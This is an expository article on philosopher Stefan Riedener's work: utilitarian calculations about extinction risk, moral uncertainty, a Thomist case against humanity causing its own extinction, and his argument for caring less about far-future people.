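# Stefan Riedener on existential risk, Thomist ethics and moral uncertainty

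## Stefan Riedener and the questions he works on

Stefan Riedener is a Swiss moral philosopher and an associate professor at the University of Bergen in Norway. He has written on how bad human extinction would be, how much people alive now owe to those who may live thousands or millions of years from now, and how to choose when one is unsure what is valuable. Many of the philosophers who have pressed these questions worked at Oxford and wanted to find out how someone with limited money and time can do the most good. Riedener studied among them but now rejects the point of view from which many of them start.

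### Career

According to the University of Bergen's *Stefan Riedener wins Young Researcher's Prize 2024*, Riedener took his first degree in Zurich and then went to Oxford for a master's degree and a doctorate. He submitted his doctoral thesis, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, at St John's College in 2015. John Broome, known for his work on the value of lives and the ethics of climate change, supervised the thesis, and Hilary Greaves helped supervise it toward the end. The thesis later became a book, *Uncertain Values* (2021). In its acknowledgments, Riedener credits William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, with introducing him to the topic.

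After Oxford he returned to Zurich, where Philosophie.ch's *Stefan Riedener* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the university's Ethics Centre. He was also a visitor at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute for philosophy, economics and psychology that studied how to do the most good and closed at the end of July 2025. The institute released one of his papers in its own series, but he was not on its staff. In the acknowledgments of *Uncertain Values* he thanks the institute for having "kindly hosted" him, and its list of publications, which marks staff and affiliates with symbols, has neither symbol beside his name. When he spoke at its seminar in June 2018, Oxford Talks' *Dr Stefan Riedener* gave his affiliation as Zurich.

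Riedener won the University of Bergen's Young Researcher's Prize for 2024. The research committee of the Faculty of Humanities awards it for outstanding work by a young researcher at the faculty. Under the rules in the committee's minutes, *Protokoll Forsknings- og forskerutdanningsutvalget (FFU)* (2019), the judges look for important new results, a sound command of method, and independent thought, and the winner receives 25,000 kroner for further academic work.

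Much of his writing is about smaller-scale morality. In papers whose abstracts are on PhilPeople, some of them co-authored, he argues that a promise turns a reason the promiser already had into a duty, and that to forgive is to give up a claim to hold the wrongdoer responsible. In these papers he also argues that gratitude can be fitting towards someone who never benefited us, and that we can owe organisations some of the things we owe people, such as keeping our promises, but not all of them.

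### Existential risk

Riedener adopts the definition of "existential risk" given by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term into academic use. An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life originating on Earth will die out early, or that it will permanently and drastically lose its potential for a good future. The second part of the definition covers outcomes that people survive, such as civilisation collapsing into a state of great suffering and never recovering. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), Riedener lists the usual sources: nuclear war, biotechnology, artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids.

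Riedener collects three figures on the risk of human extinction. Risk experts in an informal 2008 poll put the chance of extinction this century at 19 percent. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed 9.5 percent over the next hundred years. A 2015 report by the Global Challenges Foundation gave a combined chance of 5 to 10 percent for events involving climate change, nuclear war or artificial intelligence that could set off a chain ending in extinction or in a collapse without recovery. None of these figures is a measurement, and all are at least a decade old, but Riedener's argument depends little on them. It assumes that the risk is real and that people can lower it, for instance through research, arms control, work on AI safety, asteroid defence, or shelters and food supplies that would outlast a disaster. The practical question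 is then how much such efforts matter compared with everything else a person or a government could do.

### The utilitarian calculation

The most straightforward answer comes from utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. In the standard version, everyone's wellbeing counts equally, wherever and whenever they live, and creating an additional good life adds to the total. Since nobody can be sure what an action will lead to, utilitarians usually work with expected wellbeing, which they calculate by multiplying the wellbeing in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. A one percent chance of saving a thousand people is then worth as much as saving ten people for certain.

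Riedener opens his 2021 paper by applying this to two possible futures, which he calls Extinction and Survival. In Extinction, humanity dies out this century. In Survival, it lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. He thinks Survival is possible, though he doesn't predict it, and cites estimates that the Earth can sustain at least 10 billion people and will stay habitable for another 1.75 billion years.

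The number of lives in Survival follows from simple arithmetic. Ten billion people who each live for 100 years make up one "generation" per century, and a billion years holds ten million centuries:

10,000,000 centuries × 10,000,000,000 people = 10^17 lives

That is a hundred million billion people. Now suppose that some measure raises the probability of Survival, at the expense of Extinction, by one millionth of a percentage point. As a fraction this is one in a hundred million, or 10^-8. The expected gain is

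10^17 lives × 10^-8 = 10^9 lives

So a change in probability far too small for anyone to detect has the same expected value as saving about a billion lives with certainty. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on reducing existential risk.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on two of the inputs. One is the assumption that people who do not yet exist, and may never exist, count in the same way as people who do. Without that assumption, only the deaths prevented among the about 8 billion people alive today count, and the same reduction in risk is worth at most 8 × 10^9 × 10^-8 = 80 lives. Eighty lives are well worth saving, but many ordinary charities and public health measures can save as many.

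The other input is the length of the future. Riedener's example raises the probability of Survival as a whole, which means lasting the full billion years and not only getting through the present century. If the Stern Review's figure of 9.5 percent held for every century to come, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years. At 10 billion people per century, that makes some 10^11 lives, and a 10^-8 improvement in the odds of surviving this century would save around a thousand lives in expectation. The figure of a billion lives therefore depends on the danger passing or on the measure protecting people for good. A defender can reply that even a small chance of a long and safe future keeps the expected number enormous. If there is one chance in a thousand that humanity, once through this century, reaches the full billion years, a 10^-8 improvement still saves about a million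 lives in expectation. That reply seems right, but it rests the whole case on a scenario about which nobody has much evidence.

### Effective altruism and the reach of the argument

Riedener argues that something very similar happens outside utilitarianism, on any view that gives weight to expected impartial welfare, meaning wellbeing that counts the same whoever enjoys it. Suppose someone believes in rights, in keeping promises and in special duties to family, and gives the welfare of strangers only a thousandth of the weight that a utilitarian would. The billion lives then count for as much as a million would for the utilitarian, which still outweighs almost anything else that person could do with a donation.

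His main example is effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it. It does not presuppose any particular theory of what is good, and its adherents can accept that people also have other moral reasons. In practice, they give a lot of weight to impartial welfare. Riedener illustrates the result with a 2018 survey in which leaders of the movement rated measures aimed at the far future, such as reducing existential risk, 33 times as effective as measures aimed at poverty.

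The argument works only if the weight of welfare keeps growing with the number of lives. A person can grant that welfare matters without accepting the conclusion if they hold that the duty to help strangers has a limit, or that no number of merely possible lives can outweigh a serious obligation to someone who exists. But they then have to explain why the billionth life should count for less than the first, and many philosophers find that hard to do.

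Riedener was involved with effective altruism at Oxford, where it felt to him at first like a small student initiative, and he became increasingly uneasy as it grew into a global movement. He told the University of Bergen that effective altruists look at the world from outside and ask in a detached way how to do the most good overall. He thinks this is the wrong point of view because human beings are always situated somewhere in particular, and their relationships to particular people, places and things matter.

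### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the far future deserves much more moral attention than it gets, and it has a weak and a strong form. On the weak form, the fate of people in the distant future is one important moral concern among others, so someone can hold this view and still spend most of their effort on present poverty or disease. On the strong form, what we ought to do depends almost entirely on the very long-term effects of our actions. Riedener uses "longtermism" to mean the strong form, following Oxford usage. In a 2018 update, the Global Priorities Institute defined the word as the view that the moral value of our actions depends primarily on their effects on the very long-run future.

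Greaves and MacAskill gave strong longtermism its best-known formulation, which the Global Priorities Institute summarised in its report for 2018–19. They hold that in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best given what we can know beforehand is among the fairly small group of options with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. If so, an agent can often ignore the shorter-run effects when deciding. This is a claim about which options are best, and it does not follow that anyone is obliged to choose them. I may do more good by giving away my savings than by keeping them for my children's education without having a duty to give them away. Greaves and MacAskill think that a corresponding claim about duty plausibly follows, even for non-consequentialists, who do not judge actions by their results alone. One argument for that step is that when the stakes are high enough,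 morality requires us to do what is best. Another paper in the same report finds strong grounds for rejecting the step.

The calculation with 10^17 lives shows that strong longtermism gets its force from the number of future people. If they outnumber present people by more than ten million to one, and each of them counts as much as each of us, then even slight influence over their prospects will outweigh everything else. Critics can reply that we have no such influence or that we cannot predict it. They can also deny, as Riedener does, that each future person should matter to us as much as each of our contemporaries.

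### Axiology and moral uncertainty

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes and risky prospects are morally better than others. It does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. Two people can share an axiology on which one death is a better outcome than five, yet disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five, because they hold different views about duties and prohibitions.

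Philosophers disagree about axiology too, and many of their disputes bear on extinction. In *Uncertain Values* Riedener lists several from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Is it good at all to bring people into existence? Is a very large population whose lives are barely worth living better than a small one whose members live wonderful lives? Can we compare populations of different sizes at all? He thinks there are good arguments on all sides and that nobody should be certain of the answers. Yet decisions about climate change, migration, public health and catastrophic risk depend on those answers, and we can't avoid deciding by waiting until the philosophical questions are settled.

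Doubt of this kind is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than facts. A minister who does not know how much warming a given tonnage of carbon will cause is uncertain about a fact. If she learned the exact figure but still did not know whether harm to people in 300 years should count for as much as harm to people now, her remaining uncertainty would be moral. Riedener concentrates on axiological uncertainty, the part of moral uncertainty that concerns only which axiology is true. He mostly leaves aside doubts about duties and rights, because the narrower problem is simpler and much that holds for it can help with the wider one.

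Moral uncertainty gives people who reject utilitarianism a second reason to take the calculation about extinction seriously. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord considered someone who is unsure about population ethics and averages the value of each option over the competing theories, weighted by how probable each theory seems. They found that as the number of lives at stake grows, the average increasingly favours whatever is best on the "total" view, on which every good life adds value, and on the closely related critical-level view, on which a life adds value only if it is good enough to pass some threshold. This happens even if the person thinks those views are unlikely to be true.

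Suppose, using Riedener's numbers, that someone is 99 percent confident that only people alive today count, and gives the total view the remaining 1 percent. She can either save 10,000 people for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. On the view she finds nearly certain, the second option is worth 80 lives and is plainly worse. On the total view, it is worth a billion lives. One percent of a billion is 10 million, so on average the second option comes out about a thousand times better, almost entirely because of a theory she thinks is very probably false. Whether she should accept this result depends partly on whether a "life saved" on one theory is the same unit of value as a "life added" on the other, and many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense.

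### Three works and their questions

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* came out as a working paper in January 2021. It also appeared that year, under a slightly different title, in a volume on effective altruism and religion that Riedener co-edited. Riedener starts from the ethics of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas instead of from utilitarianism. He argues that, on this view, it is extremely important for humanity to avoid causing its own extinction, for reasons to do with natural law, pride and the special value of human beings.

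In his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, Riedener asks whether we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. He thinks not, because doing so would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful.

In his 2021 book *Uncertain Values*, Riedener asks how to evaluate options when we are unsure which axiology is true. He defends Expected Value Maximisation, which ranks options by their average value across axiologies, weighted by probability. Greaves and Ord examined the same kind of averaging.

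## Human extinction in the ethics of Thomas Aquinas

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who combined Aristotle's philosophy with Christian doctrine, died nearly seven centuries before anyone built a weapon that could threaten the whole species. Riedener asks what Aquinas's ethics implies now that such weapons exist. He concludes that Christians should agree with effective altruists that reducing the risk of extinction is very important, though for different reasons. If Riedener is right, a Thomist (a follower of Aquinas) can reach much the same practical conclusion as the one drawn from the calculation with 10^17 lives, without its assumptions about possible people and the length of the future.

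### The paper and the volume

The working paper became a chapter, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022), in a volume that Riedener edited with Markus Huppenbauer and Dominic Roser, a philosopher who recommends effective altruism to his fellow Christians. The correct date is 2022, although a PhilArchive entry, *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), gives 2021. The book's imprint has 2022, and Roser, posting as dominicroser (2022), announced the volume's publication in *New Publication* on 25 January of that year.

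Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer wanted *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022) to open a discussion that barely existed. According to the introduction, there were no more than a handful of academic articles on the subject, and 86 percent of the movement's members in one survey called themselves non-religious, agnostic or atheist. The book grew out of a 2019 workshop at the University of Fribourg, where the contributors presented every chapter but one. Huppenbauer, who had helped organise the workshop, died a year later, and the other two editors printed a translation of his talk.

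The contributors disagree widely. Calvin Baker argues that on a classical Indian Buddhist view, safeguarding humanity's long-term future is futile, because unenlightened beings only return to a cycle of rebirth in which suffering predominates. David Manheim holds that Orthodox Judaism cannot accept the whole framework of effective altruism but can learn from its work on which charities achieve the most. Roser thinks Christians should adopt nearly all of that framework. Huppenbauer feared that people who care only about improving the world turn into "morality machines".

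Because Christians share no single moral theory, Riedener starts from Aquinas and then argues that other Christians can accept the main premises. He considers only cases in which humanity causes its own extinction and no other intelligence takes its place. He sets aside the killing of the last generation, which would be wrong because it is killing, and looks for something wrong with extinction itself. He also treats humanity as one agent that can act well or badly as a whole. He grants that this is controversial, but he finds it plausible and thinks Aquinas assumes it too.

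### Natural law

Aquinas holds that God governs the universe by reason and that creatures ought to follow God's plan for them. People cannot know that plan directly, at least in this life, but they can know it through the inclinations God has given each kind of creature, as they know the sun by its rays. Natural law is God's plan as people can read it from those inclinations. Like everything else, human beings are inclined to stay in existence, and like other animals, they are inclined to have and raise young. Their reason also inclines them to seek the truth about God.

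Riedener builds on the inclination to have young. Aquinas described procreation as a duty of "the multitude", not of every person, and he defended celibacy. If humanity wiped itself out, the multitude would have failed in that duty. Riedener calls the failure collective, because the whole species would share in it, and comprehensive, because people have to exist to do well at anything else. It would also be irreversible.

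Aquinas drew much stricter rules from the same premise. As Riedener reads him, he allowed a childless life only for the sake of contemplation and condemned all sex that a couple know cannot produce children. Riedener thinks Christians can give up these rules and keep the premise. Social, emotional and athletic life may belong to the human end as much as contemplation does, and sex may serve to bond a couple as well as produce children. He argues that, however Christians settle these questions, it is hard to see how a species that destroys itself and leaves no heirs could be following its nature. He concedes that not all Christians have valued procreation. Paul wished that everyone were celibate like himself, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought reproduction evil.

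Many who believe in natural law think it can be wrong to prolong a person's life past its natural end, and the same might be true of a species. In a note that appears only in the published chapter, Riedener replies that species do not age and seem to have no natural endpoint. He also sees nothing unnatural in protecting ourselves from our own weapons.

The word "comprehensive" is harder to defend on Aquinas's own terms. Aquinas taught that human beings reach their final end in the next life, when they see God, and extinction on earth would not take that away from anyone who had already lived. Riedener limits his claim to this life and leaves the afterlife for another occasion. His argument still shows that no further human being would live well on earth, which is a grave loss, but I would not call it total failure in a species that had already produced many good lives.

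### Pride

A species could fail to reproduce through laziness or low appetites, but Aquinas thought pride worse than either. Pride (*superbia*) is reaching for an excellence or power beyond what God has assigned to us. Aquinas ranked it as the gravest sin because the proud person actively resists God, while others sin from weakness or ignorance. Deciding who lives and who dies is one of the powers God keeps for himself.

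Riedener argues that humanity causing its own extinction would involve pride in two ways. In most scenarios, people lose control of something they have made, such as nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence or engineered organisms, so they must have overestimated their ability to control it. Causing extinction would also amount to a decision over life and death, since it would keep an astronomical number of people from ever living.

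Here too Aquinas held views that many Christians now reject. He permitted the death penalty, forbade all suicide, and forbade abortion once the soul enters the body. Riedener suggests that God may sometimes authorise people to make decisions about life and death. Suicide in extreme pain, for instance, might express the self-love that God commands, and Aquinas held that a man who kills an innocent person at God's command does not sin. But no such permission could plausibly cover a technology that accidentally causes human extinction.

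The charge of overrated mastery is the more convincing of the two. Aquinas's text on life and death concerns killing, and it is Riedener who adds that actively preventing someone's existence usurps the same power. Every couple who use contraception do that. Riedener acknowledges this problem and suggests that love for one's partner, or for children one could not look after, might authorise contraception. But then preventing a life is wrong only when people do it for bad reasons or without care, and the number of lives prevented matters much less. The charge of overrated mastery does not depend on any claim about unborn people. It also holds when no disaster follows, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still been reckless.

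### The value of humanity

Aquinas thought that human beings are the only bodily creatures able to know God. This capacity gives them their dignity, makes them God's image, and explains why it was fitting for Christ to become a human being rather than an animal. Riedener contrasts this view with standard utilitarianism, on which a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world whose sole inhabitant is a lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas, the two worlds differ in kind. The perfection of the universe depends on the variety of goods in it, and human extinction would remove the highest good among bodily creatures.

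Aquinas also believed that everything else on earth exists for our sake, so that someone who kills another man's ox wrongs at most the owner. Riedener hopes Christians will reject this view. The "dominion" over animals that Genesis gives humans may mean that we should guard them with love and respect, and a species with that responsibility would still have a special place in creation.

Aquinas held that angels also have intellects and bear God's image, which complicates the argument. A universe without humans would still contain God's image, though no longer in a living body. Ten thousand survivors would preserve this value as well as ten billion would, so the argument gives little reason to fear a collapse that permanently left a small population living at a medieval level. Riedener counts such a collapse as an existential catastrophe in the published chapter, where he replaces Bostrom's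 definition of existential risk with one from the philosopher Toby Ord. His arguments support a narrower concern about extinction, which fits his decision to write only about that.

### Providence and the dispute with Roser

A believer may reply that a loving and all-powerful God will not let humanity die out, or will do so only for the best. Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. Faith may console Christians about accidents, but they still have to stop at red lights and check their brakes, and Aquinas demanded such care. The Bible also contains no clear promise that humanity will survive. After the Flood, God promises never again to destroy all life by water, but in the Book of Revelation the nations gather for war just before earth and heaven vanish. The published chapter adds the story of Esther, whose cousin Mordecai expects the Jews to survive whatever she does and urges her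 to act anyway.

Roser leans toward the opposite view in his chapter in *Effective Altruism and Religion*. He points out that God in the Bible often asks people to give up control, as when Gideon has to go to war with only 300 of his 32,000 men. One possible reason, which Roser calls speculative, is that some things people can affect still belong to God's domain, and he suggests that the lifespan of humanity might be one of them. In the working paper, Riedener was not sure whether Roser meant to contradict him, but in the published version he writes that Roser does, and he calls the view unstable. He argues that God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it entirely, and he cannot see why it would justify checking one's brakes somewhat less often.

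This reply works against someone who would be a little less careful about everything. Roser's suggestion about domains is different, because a person could take full care on the road and still leave humanity's lifespan to God. But if that lifespan is God's to decide, people who cut it short with their own weapons have taken over his decision, which is what Riedener means by pride. Roser's premise therefore supports precautions against self-caused extinction. It counts more against asteroid defence, where people would be trying to extend that lifespan by averting a natural event. Roser also plays down the practical difference, since he thinks most people who don't plan carefully are being thoughtless rather than trusting in God.

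The Christian creeds raise a difficulty that Riedener does not discuss. They state that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, which seems to require that some people still be alive. In a debate over *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (2022), the Catholic priest Piotr Wygnanski argued that humanity can fail in its calling as an individual can. A commenter who had left the Church objected that scripture warns of individuals being lost but promises that humanity will be there at the end. On that reading, a Christian should assign zero probability to extinction before Christ's return. Recklessness would still be sinful and terrible disasters would still be possible, but the special case against extinction would lose most of its practical force. Riedener would need to show that the creeds can be read another way.

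### Extinction as a side effect

Hardly anyone who develops a dangerous technology intends to end humanity, and for Aquinas intentions matter. He introduced what philosophers now call the doctrine of double effect, which says that people may sometimes cause a harm they may never intend, if they foresee it as a side effect of pursuing a proportionate good. For example, a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and only foresees the attacker's death. Someone might infer that causing human extinction by accident would be unfortunate but not morally wrong.

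Riedener argues that an act can be wrong even if its harm is unintended. A professor who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time intends no harm but still acts wrongly. Aquinas held that someone who kills by accident, without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. According to Riedener, Aquinas's remarks suggest that we should ask how good the intended effect is, how bad the side effect is, and whether we could achieve the good in a less harmful way. He thinks humanity's present conduct fails this test, because safety research and international agreements would lower the risk and we would lose little of what the technologies promise.

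Riedener admits in a footnote that Aquinas's treatment of risk does not fit this argument. Aquinas seems to call an effect "foreseen" only if it is certain to follow, and he wrote elsewhere that consequences which follow only by accident and seldom do not make an action worse. Riedener objects that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if only 5 percent of throws would kill someone below. He proposes restating the doctrine in terms of expected value or something close to it. The correction is sensible, but under Aquinas's own rule an unlikely extinction would probably not count at all, so the claim that small risks of extinction matter morally comes from Riedener rather than Aquinas.

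### From charity to a perfect duty

Aquinas taught that we should love those closest to us most, and the parable of the Good Samaritan is about a wounded man at the side of the road. A Christian might therefore put present poverty ahead of a remote catastrophe. One could answer by extending charity to future people. Jakub Synowiec, another contributor, argues that we can act as their neighbours by preventing humanity from causing its own extinction, according to *Book Review*, an assessment of the volume for Christian economists. Riedener does not rely on charity, which he suspects is more about making people happy than about creating happy people.

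Riedener argues that reducing the risk of self-caused extinction belongs with negative duties, which tell us what not to do, such as the duty not to kill. Aquinas's partiality towards those closer to us applies only to charity, so distance in time does not weaken these duties. Setting a trap that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as setting one that will kill someone next month. Riedener also calls the duty perfect, meaning that we must always meet it and can't make up for neglecting it by doing good elsewhere, just as a driver can't make up for speeding by giving to the poor. He concludes that Thomists should reduce the risk even if this leaves them considerably less for ordinary charity.

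Thomist ethics also limits what people may do to prevent extinction. A utilitarian would presumably have to kill an innocent scientist if doing so would lower the risk of extinction, but Aquinas held that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Thomists generally may not kill, lie or steal to save the species. Riedener thinks this will rarely matter, because research, peace agreements and work on AI safety do not require such acts.

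This step fails to avoid weighing, because the duty gets its content from the doctrine of double effect, which requires weighing good effects against bad ones. Suppose a new medical technique would save a million lives but carried a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. If the loss of humanity is worse in kind than any number of deaths, the technique is forbidden, and so is almost every powerful technology, since few of them carry no risk at all. If the loss is bad to some finite degree, we have to say how bad. The expected loss is eight lives if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, which plainly justifies the technique, but 100 million if we count 10^17 future lives, which makes it plainly wrong. The verdict therefore depends on the dispute over possible people, which the argument seemed to avoid.

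Riedener can avoid the dispute wherever a precaution requires little sacrifice. If a laboratory could remove most of the danger of its work and keep nearly all the benefits, refusing to do so would be careless however we count future people. His argument is persuasive in such cases but much less helpful when safety means giving up something valuable, which is when people most need guidance.

It is also unclear who has the duty. My duty not to endanger others requires me to check my own brakes, but not to pay for everyone else's. A government that holds nuclear weapons, or a company that builds dangerous AI, clearly has to take care. Someone who does neither does not obviously break a negative duty by giving to famine relief instead of research on engineered pandemics. Riedener addresses this by treating humanity as a single agent that endangers itself. But he also says he is not asking what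 each individual ought to do, so his advice about donations needs a further argument about each person's share of humanity's duty.

The duty does not cover natural extinction. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, nobody has put humanity at risk, and stopping it would be a rescue. Riedener thinks that letting it hit would still be a large moral failure, though perhaps a less grave one than destroying ourselves, because we ought to preserve the species and it would be prideful to assume that nothing could wipe us out. He may be right, but a duty to rescue is a positive duty, and on his account positive duties compete with charity. Asteroid defence, which he lists among the useful measures, would then compete with famine relief for money. Even the natural-law argument starts from a positive duty, since having children is an action.

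Few theologians or philosophers apart from Roser seem to have answered Riedener in print. *Book Review* covers his chapter in one sentence. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*, Wygnanski (2024) finds that faith's general response to humanity's power to destroy itself is still underdeveloped. He focuses on motivation. People seldom make sacrifices for strangers who may never exist, and he doubts that moral principles alone will persuade them to. He looks instead to the Christian hope for eternity, as described by Ratzinger (later Pope Benedict XVI), to unite believers in love with future generations.

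### Secular versions and an artificial successor

Riedener thinks that one can accept the core of his argument without believing in God. In the working paper, he traces it to two ideas that atheists can share: perfectionism, the view that we ought to develop what is best in human nature, and the view that humanity has a special value. In the published chapter, he finds both in Immanuel Kant, who held that human beings are the only material creatures that exist as ends in themselves, and that each person has a duty to cultivate their natural powers. Riedener argues that, on this view, a species that destroyed itself through carelessness would show a lack of humility towards its own dignity.

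A secular perfectionist has the advantage of not having to explain what providence would allow. But Kant's duty to cultivate one's powers is a duty to oneself, and a person who dies childless after a full life has not broken it. To derive a duty to preserve the species from it, one again has to treat humanity as a single agent with its own nature to fulfil. The idea that humanity has special value carries over more easily to a secular view, since anyone who thinks that rational beings matter in a way nothing else does has reason to regret a universe without them.

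In the remaining case, rational beings survive but humans do not. Riedener imagines that we turn ourselves into a non-human AI, and he asks whether we would have missed our end or fulfilled it by perfecting our ingenuity. He also asks whether changing a species' nature in this way would be pride, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain a better one. He leaves these questions open, and his premises seem to support different answers. The duty to procreate comes from an inclination we share with other animals, and a species that replaced itself with machines would apparently fail in that duty. But human dignity comes from the capacity to know the truth about God, and Aquinas allowed that beings without human bodies can have that capacity. A Thomist would have to decide whether a machine could have it too.

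## Reasons to care less about people in the far future

A Thomist can want humanity to survive without deciding how much each future person should matter to us, but a strong longtermist has to decide. Riedener's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that it is a mistake to hold, as strong longtermists usually do, that someone living in a million years should matter to us as much as someone living today. He uses "far future people" to mean those living ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, or later. He counts people born in the next couple of hundred years as roughly our contemporaries, so the chapter does not justify neglecting our grandchildren.

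### The argument for strong longtermism

Riedener reconstructs the usual argument from four premises:

1. The long-term future concerns an enormous number of people, perhaps 10^24.
2. Far future people should matter to us just as much as our contemporaries do.
3. We can affect whether they exist and how well they live, if only by slightly changing the odds.
4. If we can expect to affect billions or quadrillions of people, we ought to do it, and this outweighs nearly everything else, including promises, loyalty to friends and even the duty not to harm.

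A one-in-a-billion chance of affecting all these people is enough to produce a huge expected effect:

10^24 people × 10^-9 = 10^15 people

In Riedener's example, the United States can send Ukraine weapons and money and take in refugees, or it can invest in AI safety and slightly lower the risk that an AI goes out of control and causes enormous harm. Housing refugees does little for the next million years. Military aid might deter later wars of aggression, but it might also lead to a catastrophic escalation. On the four premises, the United States should presumably choose AI safety, and the 43 million Ukrainians hardly count in the decision. Actual spending followed different priorities. By late 2022 American aid to Ukraine had reached $68 billion, and the White House had asked Congress for another $37.7 billion, while yearly worldwide spending on existential risks from AI was $10 to $50 million,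 according to estimates Riedener cites.

Critics of strong longtermism often deny that we have strong reasons to create new people, that tiny chances of vast benefits are worth pursuing, or that we can foresee anything about the distant future. Riedener grants longtermists all three claims and disputes only the premise that we should care as much about people in the far future as about people today.

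### Time and kinship

The simplest reason to care less about future people would be that they live later. Philosophers call this a pure time preference, and over long periods even a tiny rate has drastic effects. If a good counts for 0.01 percent less with each year of delay, then after a million years it keeps only this fraction of its weight:

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

Our interests would then weigh over 10^43 times as much as those of people living a million years from now. All 10^24 of them together would matter far less than one person alive today, and the argument for strong longtermism would fail.

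Riedener thinks that time in itself gives us no reason to care less about people in the far future. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on without anyone noticing, you would still have just as much reason to buy your partner a gift for a birthday tomorrow. Someone who discounts future value at 0.01 percent a year would have to say that the freeze made your partner's pleasure in the gift almost 10 percent less valuable.

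Time might still matter indirectly, because relationships weaken with distance. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that the present generation as a whole is less closely related to later generations the further away they are, just as you are less closely related to your great-grandchildren than to your grandchildren. Riedener replies that no descendant can be less related to us than a stranger, and we ought to care a good deal about strangers. If 10^15 unrelated people alive today needed our help, helping them would outweigh almost everything else. Gratitude, compensation and friendship fail for the same reason, because they can justify favouring some people over strangers, but not caring less about anyone than about strangers. To block the argument, he needs a reason to care less about people in the far future than about a stranger alive now.

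### Two assumptions about welfare and the future

Riedener's reasons depend on two assumptions, which he believes but admits are controversial. The first is an objective list theory of welfare, on which a life goes well at least partly because it contains objective goods such as friendships, achievements and virtues. These are good for a person to some extent independently of what that person enjoys or wants. The second is that far future people, if they exist, will live radically different lives, in ways that we cannot foresee and can influence only very indirectly.

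Riedener can quote longtermists themselves in support of the second assumption. Ord thinks our descendants may discover "entirely new categories of value", and MacAskill and Bostrom also expect heights we cannot imagine. Riedener adds some deliberately silly examples. People with a sense for magnetic fields might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around them. Friends might merge, the chief virtue might be "post-humaneness", and our descendants might have become entirely AI.

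### Authenticity

Leah teaches Zen in Melbourne. She took it up through a former partner. One day she admits to herself that meditation bores her, that she has never felt the clarity of mind she praises to her students, and that she doesn't really understand the philosophy. She feels at home in her modern dance classes. Riedener thinks her life is inauthentic because she has built it around a value she doesn't appreciate.

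Riedener defines responding to a value in your actions as inauthentic to the extent that you don't genuinely appreciate it. Genuine appreciation requires fitting feelings, desires or beliefs about the value, held because of the features that make the thing valuable. Someone who has lost their sense of taste to COVID can compliment the cook on a soup but can't appreciate how delicious it is. Inauthentic action need not be morally wrong, but its inauthenticity counts against it, so Leah has more reason to dance than to teach Zen, other things being equal.

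On an objective list theory, anyone who cares about the welfare of far future people should care about the goods in their lives, but we cannot appreciate goods like schmusic or post-humaneness. We are worse off than Leah, who at least knows what Zen is. Riedener distinguishes caring about the particular things that are good (*de re* concern) from caring about "whatever is good" under that description (*de dicto* concern). If I give to Oxfam, I don't know whom I will help or how, but I know what sort of things make people's lives better now, and I care about those things. For people a million years away, I can only want their lives to go well, whatever that involves. Some philosophers dismiss *de dicto* concern as a kind of fetish. Riedener thinks it gives us some reason to act, but he calls acting on it deeply inauthentic. He compares it to celebrating Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*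 without knowing whether it is a book, a painting or an orphanage.

One might object that schmusic would still be art and merging would still be friendship, and that we already care about art and friendship. Riedener replies that someone who finds Arnold Schönberg's music unnerving, but zealously promotes it because it is art, is being inauthentic too. The value of art lies in particular works, and loving some of them doesn't mean you appreciate the rest.

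This reply seems right about schmusic, but much of what longtermists try to do doesn't depend on such exotic goods. Riedener concedes that if pleasure were all that mattered, we could care authentically about pleasure in the far future. His own theory says only that objective goods are part of welfare, so pain can still be bad for people. We know what pain is, so we can care *de re* about sparing future beings agony, however strange their lives are. Longtermists also want later generations to be alive and to have resources and choices they can use for whatever they value. A parent who saves for a newborn without knowing what the child will care about doesn't seem inauthentic. Riedener could say that the parent at least knows what a human life can contain, but the example suggests we can care authentically about someone's good while knowing quite little about it.

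### Meaning and contact with value

Riedener's other argument starts with an example about a sperm donor. Egan donates to a sperm bank in Buenos Aires, and Djamila uses his sperm to have a daughter, Imani, whom she brings up alone with great care. Imani has a very good life, and when she is fifty she finds Egan. He is delighted and announces that her good life gives as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's.

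Most people would say he is wrong, but it is not obvious why. Imani's life resulted from what both of them did. Egan may even have had data on children from that sperm bank and so could have expected her life to go well. Djamila had more influence on Imani, but influence alone doesn't explain the difference either. If Egan had once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, and had started the pub quarrel where her future husband's parents met, he would have shaped her life deeply, but only by accident.

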